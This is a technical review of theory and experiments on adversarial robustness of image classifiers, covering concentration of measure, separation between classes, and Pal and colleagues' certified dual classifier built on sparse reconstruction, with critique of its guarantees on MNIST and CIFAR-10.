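Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show that if a classifier gets, say, 1% of inputs wrong, then under concentration of measure nearly every input is close to an error. Enlarging the error region slightly covers at least half of the distribution, and enlarging it slightly again covers almost all of it. The argument doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

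A distribution can have both a small-volume support and strong concentration of measure. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The spheres have no volume and are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that checks whether an input's norm exceeds 1.15 is robust to any perturbation smaller than 0.15. But measure is also strongly concentrated on each sphere. If a classifier correctly classifies a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$, or 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the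 closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

The same estimate works inside a class subspace, with the subspace's dimension in place of $n$. If a class were spread evenly over the unit sphere of a 200-dimensional subspace and the error rate were 1%, the average distance to the nearest error would be at most about 0.16. For images of length 28, this bound scales to about 4.6, so concentration of measure in such a subspace would not prevent robustness to perturbations of length 0.5.

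Real images are spread unevenly, which weakens concentration of measure further. Suppose a classifier got the brightest 1% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a quarter of the total variance is due to overall brightness, as in the cropped ImageNet photographs, then images have a standard deviation of about 7 along the brightness direction. Assuming a bell curve, a perturbation of 0.5 would enlarge the error region only from 1% of images to about 1.2%. In 2019, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched image datasets for error regions that grow slowly. Those they found on CIFAR-10 grew much less than the vulnerability of trained networks would suggest, so concentration of measure probably isn't the main reason those networks are fragile.

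### A robust classifier forces small volume

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has small-volume concentration. They scale the inputs to lie in the unit ball and assume that the data are at least 0.1 from its surface, so a perturbation of size $\varepsilon\le0.1$ can't move a point outside the ball. They also assume that some classifier has a robust risk of at most $\delta$.

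The robust risk is an average over the classes, so at least one class $k$ has robust risk at most $\delta$. Let $A$ be the region the classifier labels $k$, and let $A_\varepsilon$ be the set of points in $A$ at least $\varepsilon$ from its boundary. Every example of class $k$ that the classifier labels correctly under attack lies in $A_\varepsilon$, which therefore contains at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the class.

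The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits the volume of $A_\varepsilon$. It says that if one adds every point of one set to every point of another, the $n$-th root of the result's volume is at least the sum of the $n$-th roots of the two original volumes. Adding a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ to $A_\varepsilon$ gives a set that still fits inside $A$. Writing $B$ for the unit ball,

$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n}\ge \mathrm{Vol}(A_\varepsilon)^{1/n}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n}.$$

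Since $A$ is part of $B$, the inequality still holds with $\mathrm{Vol}(A)$ in place of $\mathrm{Vol}(B)$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{Vol}(A_\varepsilon)\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

If all $K$ classes are equally common, the same holds for every class, with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$. For ten classes and a robust risk of 5%, each class has at least half its probability in its small set.

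For a CIFAR-10 image and the usual $\ell_2$ limit, $\varepsilon$ is 0.018 and the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is about $10^{-24}$. However, the proof already assumes that the data lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which takes up only $0.9^{3072}$, or about $10^{-141}$, of the unit ball's volume. If the region $A$ covers a tenth of the unit ball, for example, the conclusion already follows from this assumption. The theorem adds something only when $A$ is itself extremely small.

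A robust classifier can also exist when the data don't lie on low-dimensional subspaces. For example, suppose two classes fill balls of radius 0.2, centered at 0.5 and −0.5 on one axis. The gap between them is 0.6, so a flat boundary halfway between them is robust to any perturbation smaller than 0.3. Both balls have tiny volume in high dimensions, but unlike low-dimensional subspaces, they extend equally in every direction.

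### Are people robust classifiers?

Pal and colleagues apply the theorem to real images by pointing to human vision. People classify photographs well, and small perturbations don't seem to change their answers, so a robust classifier exists. This suggests that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images are concentrated.

The premise is plausible for small perturbations. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.5 spread over a whole CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about two gray levels out of 255. But the robust risk depends on the worst perturbation for each image, and attacks on networks find it using gradients or very many queries. Neither is practical with a person, so experiments can only put an upper limit on human robust accuracy, and probably a loose one. Pal and colleagues cite an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which adversarial examples fooled people who had little time to look. People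 also make ordinary mistakes, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6.

Even if the premise is true, we learn little about volume from it. Nearly all points in pixel space look like static, so the region that people would call "cat" is a tiny part of the space regardless of the theorem.

Fawzi and colleagues' bound holds for every classifier, including the human visual system. If people resist small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large number of inputs. They must have fewer degrees of freedom or fall into separate pieces. A generator with 100 inputs would be consistent with that resistance. This is some support for a union of low-dimensional pieces, but not for the pieces being flat.

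### Separated sets are enough

Small volume doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class $k$ needs a set $S_k$ that holds at least $1-\delta$ of its examples, and at most a share $\tau$ of its examples may lie within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. If these conditions hold, a classifier exists with a robust risk of at most $\delta+\tau$ against perturbations of size $\varepsilon$.

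The classifier outputs $k$ at points that are within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ but not within $\varepsilon$ of any other set. Its output everywhere else doesn't matter. Suppose an example lies in $S_k$ and is more than $2\varepsilon$ from all the other sets. After a perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$, it is within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and still more than $\varepsilon$ from the other sets, so the classifier outputs $k$. All but a fraction $\delta+\tau$ of the class's examples meet both conditions.

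The proof never uses volume, only separation. It also doesn't provide a way to find the sets from data.

Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might need a separation of only $\varepsilon$. That separation is not enough in general. If each class is a single point and the two points are $1.5\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker can move either one to the midpoint. A classifier gives only one label there, so it must be wrong for one of the two classes.

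Their first example with subspaces has two classes inside the cube of points with coordinates between −1 and 1. One class is uniform over the thin slab $|x_1|\le e^{-\alpha}/2$ and the other over the slab $|x_2|\le e^{-\alpha}/2$. An example of the first class is at risk only if its second coordinate is within $e^{-\alpha}/2+2\varepsilon$ of zero. That coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, so the probability is the same number. With $\alpha=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$,

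$$\frac{e^{-5}}{2}+2(0.05)\approx0.003+0.100\approx0.10,$$

and the other class gives the same result, so the robust risk is at most about 0.10. Choosing the slab whose central plane is nearer does slightly better, at about 0.07.

Each slab fills 0.34% of the cube in any number of dimensions, so its volume is not exponentially small. Pal and colleagues call a class concentrated if nearly all of it fits in a volume of order $e^{-na}$, and they calculate $a=\alpha/n-1$ for the slabs. At $\alpha=5$, $a$ is negative in high dimensions, so the condition excludes nothing.

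The slabs are also thickened subspaces of dimension $n-1$, the largest dimension a proper subspace can have, and they leave little room for larger attacks. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the nearest-plane classifier has a robust risk of about 0.71, which is worse than always predicting the same class. A typical point in the cube has length 32 in 3,072 dimensions, so an attack of this size is about as large, relative to the data, as the usual attack on CIFAR-10.

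### Angles between subspaces

Subspaces of low dimension take up much less volume. Consider the points of the unit ball that lie within a distance $\gamma$ of a $d$-dimensional subspace. Each has a component along the subspace of length at most 1 and a perpendicular component of length at most $\gamma$. If $v_m$ is the volume of the unit ball in $m$ dimensions, these points fill a volume of at most

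$$v_d\,v_{n-d}\,\gamma^{\,n-d},$$

with one factor of $\gamma$ for each perpendicular direction. A 50-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's pixel space, thickened by $\gamma=0.1$, takes up less than $10^{-2967}$ of the unit ball.

Robustness depends on the angles between the subspaces. Suppose that two classes lie on lines through the origin, that every example has length 1, and that the lines meet at an angle $\theta$ of at most 90°. The closest examples of the two classes are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so no classifier can protect both of them against perturbations larger than

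$$r=\sin(\theta/2).$$

A classifier that picks the nearest line achieves this radius, because its boundary bisects the angle between the lines. The radius is 0.71 when the lines are perpendicular and 0.09 when they are 10° apart.

The formula also holds for subspaces of higher dimension if $\theta$ is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. A perturbation shorter than $\sin(\theta/2)$ turns a unit vector by less than $\theta/2$, so the perturbed vector is still closer to its original subspace than to the other. If the data lie up to $\gamma$ away from unit-length points on their subspace, the guaranteed radius falls to $\sin(\theta/2)-\gamma$.

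For images of length 28, the guaranteed radius is 20 when the angle between subspaces is 90° and 2.4 when it is 10°. Both are well above the usual perturbation limit of 0.5. But a 99% fit leaves a residual of 2.8, which is larger than the radius at 10°, so the guarantee would no longer hold at that angle.

The smallest angle between two random 50-dimensional subspaces of CIFAR-10's pixel space is typically at least about 75°, so in principle classes could be well separated. But real classes share directions, such as overall brightness. If two subspaces share a direction, their smallest angle is zero, and the formula gives no guarantee for the class as a whole. Images far from the shared directions can still be safe, as most points in the two slabs are at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

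All linear subspaces contain the origin, so a completely black image belongs to every class subspace, and short inputs are always fragile. The radius is proportional to the length of the image, so an image with a tenth of the brightness has a tenth of the radius. Rescaling all images to the same length doesn't help, because it magnifies the perturbation of a dark image by the same factor as the image.

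A nearest-subspace classifier also has to know the subspaces. Pal and colleagues instead build theirs from training images, using sparse reconstruction.

### Distances between classes in real datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. For SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes), the table leaves out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images.

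| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Perturbation size in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues prove that if any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right under perturbations smaller than $r$. Half the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between CIFAR-10 classes is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit. The classes are also well separated in $\ell_2$. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 3.61 between classes in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which would allow an $r$ of 1.8.

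However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements cover only particular datasets, whereas the theorem is about all possible images. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because the test images are also far from training images of other classes.

Random data would pass the same test, because in high dimensions a finite sample is nearly always well separated, whether or not the classes are. If we took 50,000 images of static in CIFAR-10's format and labeled them at random, two images would typically be 22.6 apart in $\ell_2$, and probably no pair would be closer than 20. New static images would be just as far from the old ones. The classes would look better separated than CIFAR-10's, but no classifier could do better than guessing on new images.

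The $\ell_\infty$ test is especially easy to pass because two images only have to differ substantially in one of their thousands of values. The smallest distance also tends to shrink as the dataset grows. For CIFAR-10, it is 0.27 in the sample of 10,000 images and 0.21 in the full training set of 50,000. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also points out that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from its own.

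Some evidence suggests that the full ImageNet has conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024) counted 8 cases of label noise, meaning duplicate images with different labels, among 40,000 photographs. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so the full training set could have about a thousand times as many cases, which would still be less than 1% of the images.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest robust risk that any classifier could have on two equally common classes. If a cat and a dog image are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and the classifier will get at most one of them right. Now pair up as many such cats and dogs as possible, using each image only once. Every pair costs at least one error, and the best classifier makes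 no others. For general distributions, the lowest possible risk is

$$\tfrac12(1-C),$$

where $C$ is the smallest share of cats that one has to match with dogs more than $2\varepsilon$ away.

Yang and colleagues report that such lower bounds are zero for standard datasets at typical perturbation sizes. This follows from the distances, which leave no pairs to match. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between the bound and robustly trained networks grows with the perturbation size, especially on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign of how difficult robust classification is on that dataset. But part of the gap may exist only because the bound comes from a finite sample and is too optimistic about new images.

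Pal and colleagues' test has the same limitation. They treated the CIFAR-10 test set as the entire distribution and ranked the images by distance to their nearest neighbor. Keeping only the most isolated images increases the separation $\varepsilon$, but leaves out a larger share $\delta$ of the data. For each cutoff, their theorem guarantees a robust classifier on the test set. But that classifier uses the test images and their labels, so the same method would also work on randomly labeled images of noise. Pal and colleagues note that the real distribution might be arbitrarily complex.

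The distance between classes has also been a poor guide to how much noise to add during training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best amount was less than a fifth of what this distance would suggest on CIFAR-10, and about twice the suggested amount on two-dimensional data.

### Accuracy and robustness together

The most robust classifier isn't necessarily the most accurate on unperturbed images. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows this for two classes that form overlapping Gaussian clouds. If the classes are equally common, the same classifier is best in both respects. If one class is more common, protecting its examples matters more, so the best boundary under attack is closer to the less common class than the best boundary without an attack. No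 classifier can then be optimal in both respects, however much data or computation is available.

Low-dimensional structure can remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) study images of the form $x=\varphi(Wz)$, where $z$ is a short vector of hidden factors, $W$ is a matrix that maps the factors to the pixels, and $\varphi$ acts on each pixel separately. They prove that the most accurate classifier also becomes the most robust as the number of pixels grows, provided the smallest nonzero singular value of $W$ grows fast enough. This value is the least amount by which $W$ stretches a change in the factors.

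For example, suppose one factor brightens all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally. Changing it by 1 moves the image by 55 in $\ell_2$, so an attacker who can move the image by at most 0.5 can change the factor by only 0.009. A factor that affects a single pixel would offer no such protection, even if it were the only factor. Low dimension therefore helps when each factor affects many pixels. The theorem concerns only the conflict between accuracy and robustness, so both could still be poor if the classes overlap.

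An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), tests the idea on a model of MNIST zeros and sixes. In the examples shown, the most accurate classifier failed at an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 22.6 with one hidden factor, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. These perturbations are very large, since an all-white MNIST image has an $\ell_2$ length of 28 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The downward trend is therefore more informative than the exact values.

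## Classifying by sparse reconstruction from training images

Sparse reconstruction classifies a new image by writing it as a combination of a few training images and checking which classes those images come from. The idea comes from face recognition, and Pal and colleagues used it to build a classifier with a proof of robustness. The proof is correct, but it guarantees less than the experiments might lead readers to expect.

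### Faces as combinations of other faces

Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, introduced the method in 2009. They placed the aligned training photographs of all the people side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. One person's photographs under different lighting lie near a small subspace, so a new photograph $x$ should be close to a combination of a few photographs of the same person. Finding the combination with the fewest photographs is computationally hard. The method therefore minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, the $\ell_1$ norm, which tends to make most of them zero. To handle sunglasses and other obstructions, it also gives every pixel an error term of its own:

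$$\min_{c,\,e}\ \|c\|_1+\|e\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad x=Ac+e.$$

The $\ell_1$ penalty on $e$ suits errors that are large but affect only some pixels. For each person $i$, the method then keeps only the coefficients $c_i$ of that person's photographs $A_i$, and chooses the person with the smallest residual $\|x-A_ic_i-e\|_2$. The method is called sparse-representation classification (SRC).

### The dispute over sparsity

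In *Is face recognition really a compressive sensing problem?* (2011), Shi, Eriksson and colleagues argued that face photographs don't support the sparsity assumption. They used 26 photographs of each of 100 people from the AR database, with varying light and expressions and sometimes sunglasses or a scarf. If 13 photographs of a person were enough to reconstruct the other 13, the matrix of all 2,600 photographs would have a rank of at most 1,300, and its singular values should drop sharply after the 1,300th. They didn't drop sharply there or anywhere else. The coefficients of a test image were sparse only after Shi and colleagues reduced each image to 300 measurements, which forces all but 300 of the coefficients to be zero.

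They also found that ordinary least squares, which minimizes $\|x-Ac\|_2$ with no penalty on the coefficients, worked better than SRC. It recognized 95.9% of AR test images, while SRC recognized 93.1%. Computing the coefficients for all 1,300 test images took 2.7 seconds instead of 5,519. For disguised faces, they added 152 pictures of gray boxes to the training photographs so the boxes could account for the covered areas. Least squares then recognized 78.5% of people in sunglasses and 79.5% of people in scarves, while SRC recognized 40.2% and 55.2%.

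In *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011) replied that the rank test examined the wrong matrix. Their linear model applies to aligned photographs of one person's uncovered face, while the matrix combined photographs of 100 people and included disguises. When they analyzed the 14 undisguised AR photographs of each person as a separate matrix, the singular values fell quickly, but they acknowledge that this is because the database repeats the same conditions over time. Extended Yale B is better evidence because it has many more lighting conditions. After they removed shadows and highlights from its photographs, only about nine singular values per person were significant.

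They also objected to the comparison of disguised faces because SRC received only 300 measurements per image, while least squares received all 19,800 pixels. Sunglasses cover more than 300 pixels, so SRC could not have corrected for them. When both methods used full images, SRC recognized 80% of AR test faces, taking 259 seconds per image. Plain least squares recognized 68.5%, and least squares with boxes recognized 77.8%.

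On Extended Yale B, they repeated the corruption tests of the 2009 paper:

| Share of pixels affected | SRC, random pixels | Least squares, random pixels | SRC, solid block | Least squares, solid block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 87.4% |
| 40% | 100% | 96.3% | 90.3% | 76.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 60.9% |
| 60% | 99.3% | 59.4% | – | – |
| 70% | 90.7% | 38.9% | – | – |

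SRC tolerates far more scattered damage than least squares, but its advantage is smaller when the damaged pixels are next to each other. On low-resolution AR images, SRC recognized only 59.5% of people in scarves, which cover over 40% of the face, while least squares recognized 85%. Zhou, Wagner and colleagues had already addressed this weakness in *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields*, using a model in which a covered pixel's neighbors are likely to be covered too. The model raised accuracy on scarves to about 97%.

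Both sides agree that robustness comes from the $\ell_1$ norm on the residual. Shi and colleagues recommend minimizing that norm, not the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients, and Wright and colleagues reply that SRC is robust because it already penalizes the residual, $e$, in this way. SRC's success with damaged photographs is therefore not evidence that the coefficients are sparse.

It is also weak evidence about robustness to adversarial examples, because the usual $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks change nearly every pixel slightly, while the penalty on $e$ is designed for large changes to some of the pixels.

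### Separating an image from an attack

An attack that changes every pixel can still be sparse in the sense that it combines only a few known attacks. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks*, used this to recover the clean image and the type of attack at the same time. The three types they considered limit the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation.

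They put training images into one dictionary, $D_s$, with a block of columns for each class. A second dictionary, $D_a$, contains attacks computed on training images, with a block for each combination of class $i$ and attack type $j$. The attacked image $x'$ should then need only one block from each dictionary, which they look for by solving

$$\min_{c_s,\,c_a}\ \sum_i\|c_s[i]\|_2+\sum_{i,j}\|c_a[i][j]\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'=D_sc_s+D_ac_a.$$

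Because each norm covers a whole block, the penalty favors using few blocks but allows many columns within a block. In practice, the reconstruction can have a small error.

They expect attacks to combine in this way because a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is affine on each one. Within a region, the gradient of the loss is a combination of the same few vectors, one per class. The gradient at a test image is therefore a combination of the gradients at training images in the same region, if there are enough of them. With ten classes, one training image is generally not enough, because the gradients can span up to nine dimensions. The argument works best for $\ell_2$ attacks, which can follow the gradient exactly. A one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the gradient's signs, which don't combine linearly.

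Thaker and colleagues prove that the method finds the right class and attack type if the columns of the correct blocks cover the directions in their joint span densely enough and the columns of the other blocks are far enough from that span in angle. Their MNIST dictionaries probably can't meet both conditions for every input. With 200 columns per block, one class and one attack type can together span 400 dimensions. Any two such spans must overlap in MNIST's 784-dimensional space, and an image in the overlap has two equally valid explanations.

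The method worked well in their experiments anyway:

| Attack | Neural network | Blocks for images only | Blocks for images and attacks | Attack type identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B, $\ell_\infty$ size 0.02 | 15.1% | 79% | 97% | 52% |
| Yale B, $\ell_2$ size 0.75 | 4.2% | 51% | 96% | 76% |
| Yale B, $\ell_1$ size 15 | 53.7% | 81% | 96% | 39% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ size 0.3 | 0.03% | 54% | 77% | 73% |
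| MNIST, $\ell_2$ size 2 | 44.1% | 76% | 85% | 46% |
| MNIST, $\ell_1$ size 10 | 42.0% | 75% | 86% | 37% |

Guessing the attack type would be right a third of the time, so the method barely recognizes $\ell_1$ attacks. It averaged 83% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits, about 15 points higher than the best network trained against all three attacks, but only nine points higher than a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. On unattacked digits, it got 94% right, compared with 98% to 99% for the networks.

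The attacks in the table were designed to fool the neural network, so the results don't show how well the block-sparse classifier would withstand attacks aimed at it. Thaker and colleagues say their method is not primarily a defense.

They chose Yale B because its face images lie near linear subspaces. They say that the images of one digit in MNIST do not form a linear subspace, but that their model can still approximate such data by joining many small linear pieces. This is a more cautious description of MNIST than the one in Pal and colleagues' conference slides.

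### The dual classifier

Pal and colleagues keep the $\ell_1$ penalty on the coefficients but penalize the squared length of the error, which suits small changes to every pixel. With the training images as the columns of $S$, they solve

$$\min_{c,\,e}\ \|c\|_1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|e\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x=Sc+e,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ forces a closer reconstruction. Their classifier doesn't use the coefficients directly. It uses the dual problem, which has the same optimal value but a different unknown, a vector $d$ with one entry per pixel:

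$$\max_d\ \langle x,d\rangle-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|d\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\langle s_i,d\rangle|\le1\ \text{for every training image } s_i.$$

At the optimum, $d$ is $\lambda$ times the reconstruction error. Each training image restricts $d$ to the region between two parallel hyperplanes, $\langle s_i,d\rangle=1$ and $\langle s_i,d\rangle=-1$. These regions intersect in the polytope $K^\circ$. Completing the square shows that the dual solution is the projection of $\lambda x$ onto $K^\circ$, which is the point of $K^\circ$ closest to $\lambda x$.

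The walls that the projected point touches are the active constraints, and they identify the active training images. Every image with a nonzero coefficient in the reconstruction is among them. The classifier outputs the most common label among the active images. (A wall of the second kind belongs to the negative of a training image and counts as a vote for that image's class.)

If $\lambda x$ is already inside the polytope, it touches no wall, so there are no votes. For images scaled to length 1, every wall is at distance 1 from the origin, so $\lambda$ has to be greater than 1 for there to be any votes.

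Many different inputs project onto the same face of the polytope and therefore get the same label. Let $F$ be the set of points that touch exactly the walls active for $x$, and let $V$ be the cone of all combinations of the active images with nonnegative coefficients, where an image counts as negated if its second wall is the active one. The certified region consists of all inputs $x'$ for which

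$$\lambda x'=f+v,\qquad f\in F,\ v\in V.$$

To prove this, Pal and colleagues show that $f+v$ always projects back to $f$. Let $t$ be any active image, negated where necessary, and let $z$ be any point of the polytope. Then $\langle t,z\rangle\le1$, while $\langle t,f\rangle=1$, so $\langle t,z-f\rangle\le0$. Since $v$ is a combination of such images with nonnegative coefficients, $\langle v,z-f\rangle\le0$ as well. Therefore

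$$\|z-(f+v)\|_2^2\ \ge\ \|z-f\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2,$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when $z=f$. The active images, and with them the label, are the same for every input in the region. This is an exact statement, unlike the certificates from randomized smoothing, which carry a small chance of error.

### An example in the plane

Suppose class 1 has the training point $(1,0)$, class 2 has $(0,1)$, and $\lambda=2$. The polytope is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. For the input $(0.9,0.2)$, the classifier projects $(1.8,0.4)$ onto the square and gets $(1,0.4)$. This point touches only the wall of $(1,0)$, so the classifier chooses class 1.

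The face is the right-hand edge of the square without its corners, and the cone points to the right. Their sum, divided by $\lambda$, is the certified region

$$x_1\ge0.5,\qquad |x_2|<0.5.$$

The region is unbounded to the right. Its nearest boundary is $x_2=0.5$, so the largest ball that fits around the input has a radius of 0.3.

| Input | Projection of twice the input | Active training points | Output |
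|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.9,0.2)$ | $(1,0.4)$ | $(1,0)$ | class 1 |
| $(9,0.2)$ | $(1,0.4)$ | $(1,0)$ | class 1 |
| $(0.9,0.6)$ | $(1,1)$ | both | tie |
| $(0.4,0.2)$ | $(0.8,0.4)$ | none | no votes |
| $(0,0.9)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | class 2 |

A classifier that picks the nearer of the two axes would have a radius of about 0.49 at the same input. The certified region is valuable because its shape contains some very large perturbations, but in this case it doesn't give a larger $\ell_2$ guarantee.

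The certificate guarantees that the set of active images stays the same within its radius, but this set can change without changing the label. Suppose we add a third training point, $(0.8,0.6)$, and label it class 1. It becomes active along with $(1,0)$, and the radius falls from 0.3 to 0.03. Just beyond the new boundary, only $(1,0)$ is active and the predicted label is still class 1. More training data can therefore shrink the certified region without making the predictions less stable.

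Pal and colleagues give an optimization problem for the exact $\ell_2$ radius but consider it impractical, because it has a constraint for every corner of the face and high-dimensional faces can have an enormous number of corners. The printed formula also wrongly treats the region's boundaries as if they passed through the origin, and it gives −0.2 instead of 0.3 in the plane example.

An easier way to find the radius is to check the face and the cone separately, which is possible because they extend in perpendicular directions. If the active images are linearly independent, the region is defined by at most one linear inequality per wall. The radius is the distance to the nearest boundary, which is quick to compute even for 20,000 walls. The example with three points suggests that such radii would often be small.

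### What the guarantee covers

The proof does not require the data to lie near subspaces. It would also hold if the training images were random noise with random labels, although the predictions would then be no better than guesses.

The classifier's accuracy depends on the subspaces. Older results on sparse reconstruction show that if the subspaces are far enough apart and the training images cover them well, every image used in the reconstruction comes from the right class.

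They also make the certified region larger. A perturbation perpendicular to all the training images changes none of the inner products in the constraints, so the certificate holds however large the perturbation is. Ten 50-dimensional class subspaces would span at most 500 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, leaving at least 2,572 dimensions for such perturbations. However, this requires the training images to lie exactly on the subspaces, as Pal and colleagues assume. Even slight noise in a large training set would make the images span the whole space.

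The other unbounded directions come from adding more of the active images, though for real photographs they end where pixels reach full brightness. Moving along them usually makes an image look more like the predicted class, but not always. If five active images show a 3 and one shows an 8, an attacker can add any amount of the 8 and stay in the cone. The result can look almost exactly like an 8, but the certified prediction remains 3, which would then be wrong.

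Pal and colleagues describe an attacker who can make a perturbation of any size, as long as the result lies within $\varepsilon$ of any class subspace. That attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. In the plane example, the attacker could move $(0.9,0.2)$ to $(0,0.9)$, which belongs to class 2. No accurate classifier could resist this, and the theorem covers only perturbations that stay inside the polyhedron.

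*Certified Defenses Against Near-Subspace Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier and shorter paper by Pal and Vidal, defines the attacker more carefully. The perturbed image must stay near the subspace of its true class and away from places where it is also near another class's subspace. When all the data and perturbations lie exactly on the subspaces, the certified region is the set of positive linear combinations of the active images. Even then, this region is generally only part of the class subspace, so the proof doesn't cover every perturbation the attacker is allowed to make.

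### Tests on MNIST

Pal and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and scaled each one to length 1. They used 10,000 training images and set $\lambda$ to 2. The dual classifier got about 97% of 100 test images right. With a test set this small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

In their first comparison with randomized smoothing, they looked for perturbations that their certificate covers but that fool a smoothed network. For each image, they repeated two steps 20 times: changing the image, within an $\ell_2$ limit, to mislead the smoothed network, then moving it back into the dual classifier's certified region.

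The smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a perturbation size of about 0.4, or 40% of the image's length. Most of the attacked digits were still recognizable, though a few had become ambiguous. The dual classifier kept its original accuracy at every size.

The attack was aimed at the smoothed network, and every attacked image lay in a region where the dual classifier's answer is constant, so the attack could not have changed that answer. The experiment was designed to test whether the certified regions contain large perturbations that the smoothed network can't handle, and it shows that they do. It doesn't show which classifier is more robust overall.

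The certified accuracy of smoothing fell below 10% at a much smaller perturbation size, about 0.06, partly because Pal and colleagues estimated each vote from only 100 noisy copies. Even if all 100 agree, the largest radius they can certify at their confidence level is about $1.5\sigma$, or 0.03 for the smoothed classifier in their examples ($\sigma=0.02$). With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, the limit would be about 0.076.

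In a second test, Pal and colleagues looked for perturbations that change the dual classifier's prediction. The classifier's output isn't differentiable, so they used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only predicted labels. The attack succeeded on the examples they show. They conclude that the two methods have different strengths.

Pal and colleagues then applied randomized smoothing to the dual classifier and measured its certified accuracy on 500 test images. Smoothing provides an $\ell_2$ guarantee that the dual classifier otherwise lacks in practice, and they describe the result as "the best of both worlds." However, the polyhedron is certified for the original dual classifier and the ball for its smoothed version, so neither classifier has a proof covering both regions. They did not tune either method, and they expect that known improvements to smoothing would give better results.

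Finding the active images takes 11.7 seconds per image on a single processor. Smoothing repeats this step for every noisy copy, so at that speed the 200 copies used for each image would take 39 minutes, and 100,000 copies would take almost two weeks. Projecting attacked images back into the certified region took 18.1 seconds per image.

### CIFAR-10 features

For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features instead of pixels, trying two sets. One was 384 numbers from an intermediate layer of LPIPS, a network trained so that distances between its features match the differences people see between images. The other was the 128 features that SENet, the self-expressive clustering network, takes as input.

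Much as on MNIST, the dual classifier kept its accuracy inside its certified regions at perturbation sizes where the smoothed classifier's accuracy had dropped to chance. On both datasets, the theorem implies that the dual classifier keeps its accuracy inside these regions.

The dual classifier was more accurate with the SENet features than with the LPIPS features. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the SENet features being closer to a union of subspaces, while the LPIPS features correspond better to human perception. This explanation is plausible because rate reduction trains features to lie on separate subspaces. But the two sets of features also differ in size, training and how much class information they contain, so any classifier might do better with the SENet features. A more direct test would be to compare how far held-out features lie from their class subspaces in each set.

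These perturbations are also changes to the features, so the certificates don't cover changes to the pixels unless the encoder is robust. Pal and colleagues leave open whether it is.

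## Removing perturbations by projecting onto principal components

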